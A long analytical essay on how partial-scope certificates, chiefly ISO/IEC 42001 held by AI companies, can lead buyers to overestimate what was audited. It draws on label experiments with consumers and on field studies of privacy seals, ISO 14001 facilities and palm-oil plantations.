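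This matches the direction of the ten-system calculation, in which a pass was better news about the other systems when the company had not picked the audited one. But a consumer test directly measures quality, which the students were rating, so its label would probably have helped more no matter who chose the yoghurt. The students' view of the brand is better evidence that they cared about selection. Their ratings of how clearly the brand stood for something fell by 1.02 points with the organic label but by only 0.29 with the test label, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

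With ISO/IEC 42001, as with the organic label, the holder decides what to submit. Wulf's students were familiar with both organic and consumer-test labels. A buyer who assumes that the auditor chose Larkin's chatbot for assessment could read the certificate as a consumer test and think better of the ranking tool than the evidence allows.

### When the uncertified product gains

The losses in the peanut and coffee experiments do not occur for every brand. When 135 students judged juices, an organic label on one of an unknown brand's juices made that juice seem more natural by 1.47 points, and Wulf estimated that 0.95 points carried over to the brand's uncertified juice. For a well-known brand, the label had no significant effect even on the certified juice.

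Price also affected how a certified product changed ratings of an uncertified one. In an experiment with 132 consumers, comparison with an organic jam at the same price did not directly lower the rating of an uncertified jam, and consumers' better opinion of the organic jam raised that rating by 0.72 points. When the organic jam cost more, the comparison lowered the uncertified jam's rating by 0.60 points, which outweighed the gain.

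Wulf also recorded real purchases in a discount food store. In one week the store kept its own brand's organic yoghurt on a distant shelf, and in another it put the organic yoghurt between its ordinary yoghurt and a competitor's. The store's ordinary yoghurt rose from 28% of sales among the three (36 of 130 pots) to 40% (68 of 172), with most of the gain coming from the competitor's share. The customers were spending their own money and did not know anyone was watching. But the study covered only one store, with one week for each arrangement, so other differences between the weeks could have contributed to the rise.

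In an earlier study, *Do “good” food products make others look “bad”?*, Binnekamp and Ingenbleek (2008) used experiments and focus groups, with written scenarios and pictures, to look for harm to a store's uncertified products. They found none and concluded that retailers had little reason to worry, though they had tested only a limited range of materials and methods.

### What people conclude about the company

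Ingenbleek later got different results in the experiment closest to Larkin's case. Anagnostou, Ingenbleek and van Trijp (2015), in *Sustainability labelling as a challenge to legitimacy*, asked participants to imagine shopping for their usual brand of coffee. The publisher's *Executive summary of “Sustainability labelling as a challenge to legitimacy”* (2015) gives the details. The 166 participants came from a Dutch university, and most named a market-leading brand as their favorite. They found this brand next to either an organic fair-trade version from the same brand, a certified coffee from an unfamiliar brand, or other well-known coffees without the certification.

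When the certified coffee came from their usual brand, participants thought worse of the brand's uncertified coffee, both in quality and in social and environmental performance. But they thought better of the company in general and of its social responsibility. The summary does not report how much either opinion changed.

If AI buyers reacted the same way, a retailer might come to see Larkin as a responsible company but trust its ranking tool less than before. This halo effect would not help Larkin sell the tool. However, the coffee drinkers saw the certified and uncertified products side by side. Larkin's home page makes a claim about "our AI" without showing that four of its systems are uncertified. Visitors who don't see that contrast may think better of the company and trust the ranking tool no less than before.

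Parents buying baby food are a little more like professional purchasers than students choosing peanuts are, because they care about the decision and take time over it. Faupel's *Abstrahleffekte in teilzertifizierten Sortimenten* ("Spillover effects in partly certified product ranges", 2024) reports an experiment in which 191 parents saw two jars from either the well-known brand HiPP or an invented one, Vitakind. Some saw an organic seal on one jar, some saw the seal of the testing company TÜV SÜD, and the rest saw no seal.

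For the invented brand, either seal improved both the perceived quality of the uncertified jar and parents' attitude to the brand. Parents considered the TÜV seal a poor match for baby food, but this made no difference. For HiPP, the organic seal changed neither measure, while the TÜV seal lowered the perceived quality of the uncertified jar. Faupel reports in the text that the TÜV seal also damaged attitudes to HiPP, but one of her summary tables lists this effect as positive, so that result is best left aside.

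In both Wulf's and Faupel's experiments, an unknown brand gained most from a partial certificate. We would expect this from people who reason well, since someone who knows nothing about a company should learn more from any single fact about it. By analogy, a start-up with one certified AI system would benefit more than a famous developer. The experiments don't show whether the start-up's customers would be misled, because neither author compared the ratings with the actual quality of the uncertified products. A higher rating may have been a mistake or a sensible guess.

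Faupel also tested whether the number of certified products matters, which is relevant to proposals to require a wider scope. She showed parents four HiPP jars, of which none, one or three had an organic seal. Neither one seal nor three measurably changed parents' opinions of the uncertified products or the brand, possibly because the brand was so familiar that their opinions were already settled.

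More strikingly, many parents misreported whether the jars had seals, which Faupel had made as inconspicuous as they are on real jars. Of 295 parents, 89 reported that no jar had a seal when at least one did, and 39 reported a seal when there was none. Faupel removed these 128 people from the analysis, as is usual, and in several of her experiments Wulf also excluded participants who misreported the labels. Their results therefore describe attentive buyers, and hurried buyers may miss a certificate or remember one that wasn't there.

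### Labels on AI systems

Studies of AI labels have mostly examined whether people trust the labelled system, rather than what they conclude about its maker. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), on programs that give investment advice, describes the evidence as mixed. It cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect, and a 2008 study in which labels did not change trust, possibly because participants did not know or understand them. It also describes 2020 research suggesting that a label can raise trust in a system people consider untrustworthy, but adds nothing once they trust the system enough.

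What people say about certificates may differ from how they respond to them. The same paper cites survey data in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisors called designations or certification very important when looking for a financial advisor. Those answers concern advisors in general and do not show that a badge would change anyone's choice of program. If a label does not raise trust in the chatbot it covers, Larkin also has less trust to transfer to the ranking tool.

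Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) disagreed about who should issue AI labels. One wanted a central issuer so that companies could not make up their own labels, while others cared more about whether the result was correct. One interviewee distinguished trusting AI in general from trusting a label as a guide to a model's performance. Another worried that technical measurements would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. Interviews like these can show how people think about a label, but they can't measure how many would misread its scope.

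### Whether an explanation corrects the belief

Participants in the food experiments could see the certificate's scope because one package had the label and the next did not. A scope statement in an attached document is much easier to miss, and a reader who finds it must still understand what it excludes.

Boe-Lillegraven and Demmers (2025), in *Leveling up on labels?*, tested whether explaining environmental labels changes what people choose. They had 300 Americans, matched to the population, choose repeatedly among shampoos. Each bottle had one of four labels or none. Outside organizations issue two of the labels, B Corp for a whole company and Green Seal for a product. The other two were self-made, "Eco Sustainable Business" for the company and "Eco Product" for the shampoo. Half of the participants first read what each label meant.

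Without the explanations, people liked the company's self-made label best. Their choices imply that they would have preferred it to B Corp by a little over two to one on otherwise identical shampoos. With the explanations, the preference reversed to nearly two to one in favor of B Corp, so a short text was enough to make people value outside verification.

Explaining the labels had much less effect on how participants chose between company and product labels. Those who had read the explanations still did not clearly prefer company labels. They may have understood the difference but not cared, since someone buying shampoo has little reason to care about the company's other goods. The experiment measured choices, not beliefs, so it cannot show whether participants were indifferent or misunderstood the difference. It gives some reason to expect that buyers of AI products will respond more readily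 to the fact that an outside body checked something than to the limits of what it checked.

The Oreo experiment gives less reason to expect explanations to help. The students could see the correct figure and still made an unwarranted comparison. A scope statement might fail in the same way. The retailer could read that the certificate covers the chatbot and still conclude that a company with such a chatbot must run everything carefully. To prevent that, a notice would probably have to name the uncertified product.

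### An experiment with procurement staff

The participants in these label experiments were mainly students, parents and other consumers. Professional purchasers, unlike most consumers, may have a checklist, a colleague in the security department and the authority to demand documents. They may also have many suppliers to approve in little time and a form with a box marked "certified". Experiments in which consumers rate products such as yoghurt cannot show which of these conditions matter more.

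A direct test would ask several hundred purchasers to assess Larkin's applicant-ranking tool from a realistic supplier file. The researchers would randomly assign each purchaser to one of four versions:

- no certificate;
- Larkin's home-page claim with an ISO/IEC 42001 badge;
- the same claim and badge, with the certificate and its scope statement in an attachment;
- the claim and badge with a sentence beside them: "This certificate covers our customer-service chatbot. The auditors did not examine our applicant-ranking tool."

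Each purchaser would then say whether an outside auditor has examined how Larkin manages the ranking tool, answering "yes", "no" or "cannot tell from the file". In the second version, the correct answer is "cannot tell". In the third and fourth it is "no", if the scope statement clearly excludes the tool. The share answering "yes" would measure how often purchasers overestimate the scope. Software could record who opened the attachment, to separate purchasers who never saw the scope statement from those who saw it and misunderstood it.

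Second, the researchers would ask purchasers how likely the ranking tool is to pass its own audit. A higher estimate from purchasers who saw the chatbot certificate would not by itself be an error. To test their reasoning, the researchers could tell some purchasers that Larkin chose the chatbot for certification and others that the certification body picked it at random. Purchasers who take selection into account should give a lower estimate when Larkin chose. Finally, all purchasers would decide whether to approve the tool, reject it or request more documents, because a wrong belief does less damage if the purchaser then asks for an audit report on the ranking tool.

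If 40% of purchasers read too much into the badge alone and the plain sentence reduced this to 25%, such a study would need about 150 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same file could carry an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, for information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls. Purchasers have had more practice with those documents, so comparing them with ISO/IEC 42001 would show whether people learn from experience to check the scope.

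## What AI companies' certificates cover and what their announcements say

Buyers who look up well-known AI suppliers find documents much like those in Larkin's file. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI all tell customers that they hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. For each company, a buyer can compare an official description of the certificate's scope with the company's publicity and with how outsiders interpreted it.

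Outside coverage relied mostly on the companies' announcements. AWS News, a site that condenses AWS posts, covered the AWS certificate in *AWS achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Artificial Intelligence Management System accredited certification* (2024). Enterprise AI World, a trade outlet, covered two others in *Anthropic Becomes One of the First Frontier AI Labs* and *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*. Windows Report covered a later audit at Microsoft in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. The CEPA article covered the whole market and opened by counting ISO/IEC 42001 among the six companies' "AI safety and security credentials".

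| Holder | Scope in the company's official texts | The company's publicity | An outside account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe (November 2024) | "continual commitment of AWS to responsible AI practices" | AWS News: "commitment to responsible AI innovation" |
| Microsoft (365) | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat | "a pivotal achievement in our dedication to responsible AI" | Windows Report: "AI Security Audit" |
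| Microsoft (Azure) | Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot | "underscores Microsoft's commitment" to responsible AI | Enterprise AI World: Microsoft "cements its commitment" |
| Anthropic | A list for "commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API" | "underscores our commitment to AI safety" | Enterprise AI World: "strong commitment to AI safety" |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly" | CEPA: a safety and security credential |
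| IBM | Granite language models | "first major open-source AI model developer" to earn the certificate | CEPA: the same |
| OpenAI | "consumer and business AI products and models" | A badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified" | CEPA: the same |

### From certified products to a committed company

In the announcement, Duffer named the four AWS services the certificate covers: Bedrock, through which customers use language models; Q Business, a workplace assistant; Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. AWS completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. In *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*, Patil names the same four services and then credits the result to the commitment of AWS as a whole.

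The word "commitment" appears in nearly every announcement, and is hard to call false because ISO/IEC 42001 places requirements on top management. As with Larkin, though, its accuracy depends largely on who counted as top management. If that was the head of a group of AI services, Patil has attributed that person's commitment to a company with far more products.

The headline of IBM's announcement, Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, also attributes the certificate to the company, but the text limits it to the Granite language models. Certification took under three months, and the auditors found no non-conformities (failures to meet a requirement). Gauthier and Leist call this a "testament to IBM's mature AI governance practices", although the auditors had examined the management of one family of models.

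Microsoft put the product names in its headlines. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced the first certificate in March 2025, and Microsoft later announced another for Azure AI Foundry Models (its catalogue of models for developers) and Security Copilot. Both announcements also mention the company's dedication or commitment. Purchasers have some reason to extend the finding beyond the certified products, because Microsoft runs a company-wide Responsible AI program and each team describes its certificate as confirmation that it applies that program. An auditor who saw the program working in Copilot has learned something about the rules for other Microsoft products, but not whether the other teams follow them.

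Anthropic's announcement is the least specific about scope. Anthropic (2025) reported certification of "our AI management system" and named no product. An Anthropic help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 among other credentials, but its first line limits the page to commercial products, and it sends people with Free, Pro or Max plans elsewhere. Perhaps the certificate covers only the commercial products, or perhaps Anthropic wrote the page for business customers and the certificate covers more. The certificate itself would show which is true, and Anthropic says it is on its Trust Center. Neither the announcement nor the help page mentions unreleased models, where portfolio blindness would do the most harm. A Claude Pro subscriber who reads only the announcement has no reason to suspect that the certificate might not cover Claude Pro.

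None of this proves that anyone meant to mislead. A company trying to hide a narrow scope would hardly name two products in its headline, as Microsoft did, and Duffer could have left out the four services. Publicity departments like to write about the company and use the certificate as an occasion to do so, which may mislead a hurried reader even if nobody intended it.

### A link to the wrong list

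Patil's post also refers readers to a list of services that is for certificates other than ISO/IEC 42001. It describes AWS's *ISO and CSA STAR Certified* page as the "full list" of services certified under ISO standards. In June 2026 that page listed about 180 services, including AI products outside the original four, such as Rekognition, which analyzes images, and Fraud Detector. The certificates for that list cover matters such as information security, privacy and quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the standards at the top of the page.

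A purchaser considering Rekognition could therefore read about responsible AI, follow the link, find the product on a list of ISO-certified services and wrongly conclude that the AI certificate covers it, even though each page is accurate. AWS may have widened the scope of its AI certificate since 2024, but its question-and-answer page, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, names no services and refers readers to the certificate for the current list.

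On that page, AWS also warns against a similar mistake, saying that a customer that builds on AWS is "not automatically certified by association". AWS does not add that the certification of one of its own services does not extend to another.

### When the claim is about the wrong thing

Google's certificate is among the widest in scope. According to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*, it covers Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app, so Workspace buyers are right to assume it applies to their product. But Google overstated what the auditors had checked.

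Google told customers in *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (6 December 2024) that ISO/IEC 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". Auditors of a management system are not asked to judge whether a product was developed responsibly. Google Cloud's compliance page claims less, noting that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

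*Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024) appeared twelve days later. It names no products in connection with the certificate, but offers customers further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". A buyer could take that to mean that someone had measured the services against a common threshold, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not contain one.

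Certification bodies describe certification very differently. EY CertifyPoint states on Google Cloud's quality management certificate, issued under a different standard, that the document gives no "assurance on the performance of the organization" because auditors work from samples. It also requires any promotion to keep to "the scope and nature of certification". With Gemini, Google kept to the scope of certification but misdescribed its nature.

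### How an AI management audit became a security audit

In March 2026 auditors returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot and recorded no non-conformities and no suggestions for improvement. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, they evaluated the AI management system, including governance, risk assessment, data management, human oversight and suppliers. Windows Report gives much the same description under a headline that calls it an "AI Security Audit". Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* and the Polish site CentrumXP's *Microsoft 365 Copilot przeszedł kluczowy audyt bezpieczeństwa z doskonałym wynikiem* ("passed a key security audit with a perfect result") also call it a security audit.

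The auditors reported that they found no failures in how Microsoft manages Copilot. In the headlines, "zero issues" sounds like a property of Copilot itself. Copilot could have had many faults that year, and the result would have been the same if Microsoft recorded and handled them properly. Someone who saw only the headlines might also imagine that specialists tried to break into Copilot and failed. AI management touches on security, but a company that wants its information security audited uses ISO/IEC 27001.

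Microsoft itself called the result a "recertification", and several outlets repeated the word. Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* also uses it but identifies the March visit as a surveillance audit. One would expect a surveillance audit a year after certification, whereas "recertification" suggests that the auditors reviewed the whole system again. Collab365 also reminds customers that the certificate does not cover their own files, permissions or agents. The auditor is therefore not responsible if an employer lets Copilot read poorly protected salary records.

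Copilot had changed in the meantime. It originally relied mainly on OpenAI's technology, and customers can now also choose Anthropic's Claude models. A product certificate for the 2025 version might have needed new tests, but the management-system certificate could continue because it covers how Microsoft reviews a new model before adding it. A buyer who took the 2025 certificate as a verdict on Copilot's answers would now be applying it to answers that sometimes come from different models.

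Microsoft wrote that the Azure certification "underscores" its commitment. Enterprise AI World named both products correctly but stated Microsoft's opinion of itself as fact, writing that the company "cements its commitment toward responsible, secure AI". CEPA's article is more careful than its first paragraph suggests. Further down, it explains that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification "for parts of their AI operations" and that the certificate doesn't guarantee accurate or unbiased answers.

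### Does OpenAI have the certificate?

CEPA counts OpenAI among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but much of what OpenAI publishes would lead a buyer to doubt it. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, covers eight enterprise products and three audit programs: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, which covers privacy. It has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001. The standard is also missing from the lists of certifications at the top of OpenAI's *Trust Portal* and in its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

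CEPA is right, according to OpenAI. A fourth page, OpenAI's *Security & privacy*, describes an ISO/IEC 42001 management system that covers the company's "consumer and business AI products and models". The page also displays a badge reading "ISO 42001 Certified". Without the badge, it would be unclear whether the system is certified, because OpenAI writes that it maintains "certifications" for security and privacy but a "Management System" for AI, which a company can maintain without hiring an auditor. The page does not name the certification body. The grid of products has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so the certificate's absence there is not evidence against it.

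The stated scope is broad. OpenAI says the system covers it as an "AI producer" and "AI provider". Schellman, the certification body that audited AWS, Anthropic, IBM and Oracle, explains that a producer designs, develops, tests and deploys products or services that use AI. But OpenAI doesn't mention its role as a user of AI, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the auditors examined the agents OpenAI's own staff work with.

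Websites that collect such facts for buyers give conflicting answers. StackPosture's *OpenAI* marks the certificate as verified on 10 June 2026, while TrustAtlas' *Procurement Pack* lists "No / not disclosed", which doesn't distinguish between having no certificate and not disclosing one. Neither site is an authority, but a busy buyer may check one of them instead of reading four OpenAI pages.

### Clear disclosure, and where it stops

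OpenAI's grid covers only three programs, but it is a good model for how to present them. A buyer can find a product's row and see which audits apply. Six of the eight enterprise products have all three marks, while ChatGPT Business and Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, have two each, so readers can see that coverage varies by product. However, a blank can mean either that the product is out of scope or that the program does not apply to it. The grid also has no row for the consumer version of ChatGPT, so people who use that version have to work out what its absence means.

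The Trust Portal's wording is much less precise: "Our products are also ISO 27001, 27017, 27018, and 27701 certified." An update on the same page limits the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The portal's introduction names those business services, which gives visitors some warning, but "our products" would normally include the consumer version of ChatGPT, which most people know best. The sentence also describes products as certified, as Google's did, although the certificates cover management systems.

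Unlike the other companies' announcements, Oracle's disclosure lists five separate AI management systems, each with its own certified area: cloud AI services, health, life sciences, business applications and NetSuite, its software for running a company. Oracle also names the individual services within most of them. A customer for the health software can therefore see that the NetSuite audit did not cover it. Elsewhere, Oracle refers only to "Oracle's certified framework", which makes the five systems sound like one.

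Microsoft's official list, by contrast, understates what is certified. In April 2026, Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* named only Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as services in scope. It omitted the products in the Azure announcement and Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents that Microsoft had brought under the 365 certificate by the March audit. CentrumXP counted eight certified Microsoft products, including GitHub Copilot and a version of Dragon Copilot for radiologists. A buyer of Security Copilot who trusted the overview would have believed that no certificate covered it. Buyers can more easily underestimate or overestimate a certificate's scope when each product team keeps its own list.

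### What a buyer can read without an account

Automation Anywhere, which sells software for automating office work, publishes its certificate. A-LIGN (2025) issued it in October 2025 for "all AI based automation software products, service platforms and solutions" delivered to customers. The certificate lists what this scope includes, even the outside models that the products run on, from suppliers such as Google and AWS. Few claims about "our AI" would go beyond this scope, though AI that the company uses only internally appears to lie outside it. The auditors examined how Automation Anywhere manages the outside models but did not certify the models themselves.

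Other holders make buyers take an extra step:

- AWS customers can get the certificate from the AWS Management Console, the site where they run their services.
- Oracle refers buyers to the auditor or to the customer's account team.
- Google directs them to IAF CertSearch, an international database of certificates, and suggests that potential customers ask the sales department.
- Microsoft provides the certificate through its Service Trust Portal, together with the audit report, which a buyer would not normally see.
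- OpenAI has put its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate on public view but keeps the SOC 2 report for customers with an account.

A good title can show buyers the main limits of a certificate's scope before they open it. Salesforce's public list of documents names its *ISO 42001* certificate after the products it covers, "Salesforce AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI".

Public registries could do this for every holder, but their entries vary. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes security in cloud computing, runs a registry called STAR. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the company's name, a date and a description of ISO/IEC 42001, but not the products the certificate covers. Its *STAR Registry Listing for OpenAI API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Teams, ChatGPT Edu* (2024) names products in the title, so it is clearer about what it covers, although it records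 a self-assessment, which involves less outside checking than Anthropic's certificate.

In October 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched an AI version of the registry, and Microsoft was soon listed in it. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Vaiti, 2025), a post on the Microsoft 365 Copilot blog, describes Microsoft as "one of the first organizations" to reach the second of the registry's two levels.

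The registry has since added AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. An auditor assesses both the agent and how the company manages it, which brings the scheme closer to a product certificate. However, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the designation appears on the provider's listing and helps buyers identify "providers whose AI agents have undergone third-party assessment". If Larkin had one agent assessed and later sold three, a buyer would need the listing to name the assessed agent, because otherwise a certificate for one product would again seem to apply to the whole company.

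### Signs of what buyers conclude

All these texts come from large companies with compliance departments. A smaller supplier might publish something much vaguer or have only one product to describe. More importantly, comparing an announcement's claim with a certificate's scope doesn't directly show what buyers believe, though there is a little evidence of how they reason.

In its *Procurement Pack* for Anthropic, a summary that a purchaser could paste into a file, TrustAtlas calls the company the "default safe choice" for most businesses adopting AI. Its reasons include Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the company's policy on customer data, and the incorrect claim that it is absent from the major copyright suits. TrustAtlas therefore draws a conclusion about the whole company partly from a certificate, without mentioning the certificate's scope. It is impossible to tell how much the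 certificate contributed to that conclusion.

People have asked on customer forums which products a company's certifications cover, and have had trouble getting an answer. In *Trust Portal compliance certifications*, a customer who had seen several certifications and several products on OpenAI's portal wanted to know whether every certification applied to every product. In *SOC compliance for Google Vertex AI Gemini API*, a user could find the reports for Google's AI platform but not whether they included the Gemini API. In *Is CoPilot for Microsoft 365 ISO:27001 certified?*, ZoeCEL (2024) needed the answer for a legal department, but had found only references to a certificate for Microsoft's security Copilot and nothing definite about the Copilot for Microsoft 365 that ZoeCEL's company planned to try. Another user replied that it probably wasn't certified yet, since otherwise Microsoft would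 have listed it.

All three were asking mainly about security audits, which are more familiar to purchasers than ISO/IEC 42001. They had noticed that a certificate for one product might not cover another, but they couldn't tell from what the companies had published whether it did. Their posts aren't evidence of how common such caution is, because a purchaser who assumed that the certificate covered everything would have had no reason to ask.

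## Field studies of conduct outside the certified scope

A buyer who can't find out whether Larkin's certificate covers the ranking tool may instead assume that companies with certificates usually behave well. Researchers have checked similar assumptions against the records of websites, factories and palm-oil plantations.

These studies can reveal three different problems. If nobody at Larkin reads the complaints about its certified chatbot, the auditing was weak. If Larkin submitted the chatbot because it was the easiest system to get through an audit, the problem is selection. And if Larkin manages its ranking tool worse than uncertified companies manage theirs, the problem is its conduct outside the scope. Weak auditing would undermine a company-wide certificate just as much as a certificate for one product, so only selection and outside conduct bear directly on partial scope.

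The studies also differ in what they try to estimate. A buyer needs to know whether certified companies behave better than others, for whatever reason. Many researchers want to know whether certification made them behave better, so they try to remove every earlier difference between the companies. These two questions can have different answers. If careful companies are the ones that get certified, the certificate is useful to a buyer even if it changes nothing. Certification can also improve companies that started far behind but still leave them worse than others, in which case the certificate can be a poor guide.

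### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites displayed on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared its membership list with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a new email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also used virtual computers to install the programs that sites offered and check them for spyware. Among roughly half a million of the most visited sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) failed these tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The journal version, *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011), reports the same result.

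Nearly 95% of the sites with seals passed the test, but they were more likely to fail than sites without seals, so visitors were wrong to take a seal as a good sign. The difference remained after Edelman adjusted for traffic and type of site, which could matter because popular or commercial sites might be more likely both to buy a seal and to fail. It was smaller, but still present, when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads.

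SiteAdvisor mostly tested things that TRUSTe's privacy seal did not cover. TRUSTe required a site to disclose how it used personal information and to accept complaints, but it did not restrict the software a site offered, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. In January 2006 TRUSTe listed direct-revenue.com as a member. The company behind that site made advertising software known to install itself without users' consent, disguise itself as a printer driver and resist removal.

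The main objection to the study is that SiteAdvisor measured things TRUSTe never promised, so its tests can't show that TRUSTe's seals were false. The tests can still show that the seal was a bad guide for visitors who took it as a sign of good conduct in general, as Edelman thinks many did. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Weak auditing probably contributed. According to Edelman, TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion and called its processes rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Those figures are compatible with Edelman's, because a scheme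 that rejects 12% of applicants can still certify a worse group of sites than people would encounter at random if bad sites are more eager to apply.

Sites with a rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. Only 3 of 287 failed SiteAdvisor's tests, although with so few failures the advantage over ordinary sites could be due to chance. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its evaluations were slow, few companies joined, and it later closed the program to new applicants.

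TRUSTe's membership also got worse over time. By SiteAdvisor's measure, 1.8% of the sites with seals in January 2000 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those with seals in January 2006. Edelman had no tests from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites found untrustworthy later had always been untrustworthy. If he is right, the first holders of a seal are a poor guide to who will seek it once it is well known. Buyers could therefore be misled if they judge ISO/IEC 42001 by its early holders, which include some of the most closely watched companies in the world.

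### Good and bad practice behind ISO 14001 certificates

Comparing ISO/IEC 42001 to TRUSTe is somewhat unfair because TRUSTe's checks are weak. The environmental standard ISO 14001 is a closer comparison because it also covers a management system.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities classed as major sources of pollution under clean-air law. By the end of 2001, 151 of them were certified to ISO 14001, a standard that does not require holders to show better compliance with the law. The average facility violated air-pollution rules for 11% of 2000 and 2001, or nearly three months out of 24. After adjusting for each facility's earlier violations, inspections, size and industry, Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification cut this by 7.7 percentage points, or a little under two months.

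The main threat to this estimate is that facilities chose whether to join. The statistical model predicts which ones would join, then corrects the comparison accordingly. The correction assumes that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to seek a certificate. Timing is also a problem, because a facility certified late in 2001 counts as certified even though most of its two-year record predates the certificate.

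In the same model, facilities with higher emissions and more frequent inspections were more likely to join, which does not suggest that the cleanest facilities came forward. Facilities with a middling compliance record were also more likely to join than those that were always or never in compliance, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation. These comparisons are among facilities in general, so they do not show which of its own plants a company puts forward.

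Potoski and Prakash also interviewed managers of certified plants. One imagined a car buyer comparing a certified company with an uncertified one and concluding that "Company A is more environmentally sensitive". The manager spoke of the company as certified, although the certificates in the study belonged to individual facilities.

Other studies reach different conclusions about how much ISO 14001 achieves. *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), covering more than 3,000 American facilities, found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the rest, again after adjusting for their earlier records. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 116 Swedish manufacturers over 12 years, 66 with a management system based on the standard and 50 without one. After accounting for improvements that firms had made before adopting the standard, it found no statistically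 significant differences in six environmental areas. With so few firms, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

Part of the disagreement may come from how seriously certificate holders take the standard. In *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2005) found that certified firms in China chose how far to comply based on their own capabilities, what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. Certified facilities have better environmental results than uncertified ones only when they carry out ISO 14001's requirements well, so the advantage can disappear when researchers group all certified facilities together. The average hides a good deal of variation, which the certificate does not reveal either.

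All of this evidence concerns practice inside the certified scope. It gives Larkin's chatbot customers a reason to ask how the company uses its management system from day to day. It is of almost no use to the retailer, because these comparisons do not separately examine the uncertified plants of companies that hold certificates elsewhere.

### Which plantations companies certify

The evidence from palm oil is better because satellites photograph both certified and uncertified land. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO) certifies mills together with the plantations that supply them. Members can certify some of their plantations before others, so partial certification is common.

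*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2018) mapped 2,331 plantations and tracked their tree cover from 2001 to 2015. Of the plantations, 163 had completed or begun certification, and another 228 belonged to RSPO members but remained uncertified. The data included 59 member companies, 25 of which had certified no plantations.

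Certification seems to have reduced deforestation on the plantations it covered. Carlson and colleagues matched certified plantations with uncertified ones in the same region that had similar histories up to 2008. They estimated that certification cut annual deforestation by a third, from 9.8% to 6.6%. They detected no effect on clearing in peatland forests, and the evidence did not support an effect on fires.

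However, the certified plantations had little forest to save. In 2000, forest covered 12% of the land in plantations that later gained certification, compared with 36% in the others. By 2015, certified plantations held 330 square kilometers of forest, less than 1% of the forest remaining in Indonesian oil-palm plantations. Certification saved an estimated 21 square kilometers.

Companies typically certified their oldest plantations first, and these had the least forest left. They may not have intended to mislead buyers, since RSPO rules require a working mill, so a company must plant a good deal of land before it can apply, and newer land costs more to audit. The company in the ten-system calculation submitted a system it knew to be sound, whereas palm-oil companies submitted land with little forest left for the rules to protect. Whatever a company's reason for choosing such land, good behavior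 there is weak evidence of how it will behave where it still has forest to clear. An AI company could similarly certify an old product with few risky functions and leave out its new agent.

The certified plantations lost 84% of their forest between 2000 and 2015, while uncertified plantations lost 38%. About 97% of the loss on certified land came before the company announced its intention to certify. Certification may therefore have slowed deforestation, but a buyer who took the certificate as a sign that the land had kept its forest would have been badly wrong.

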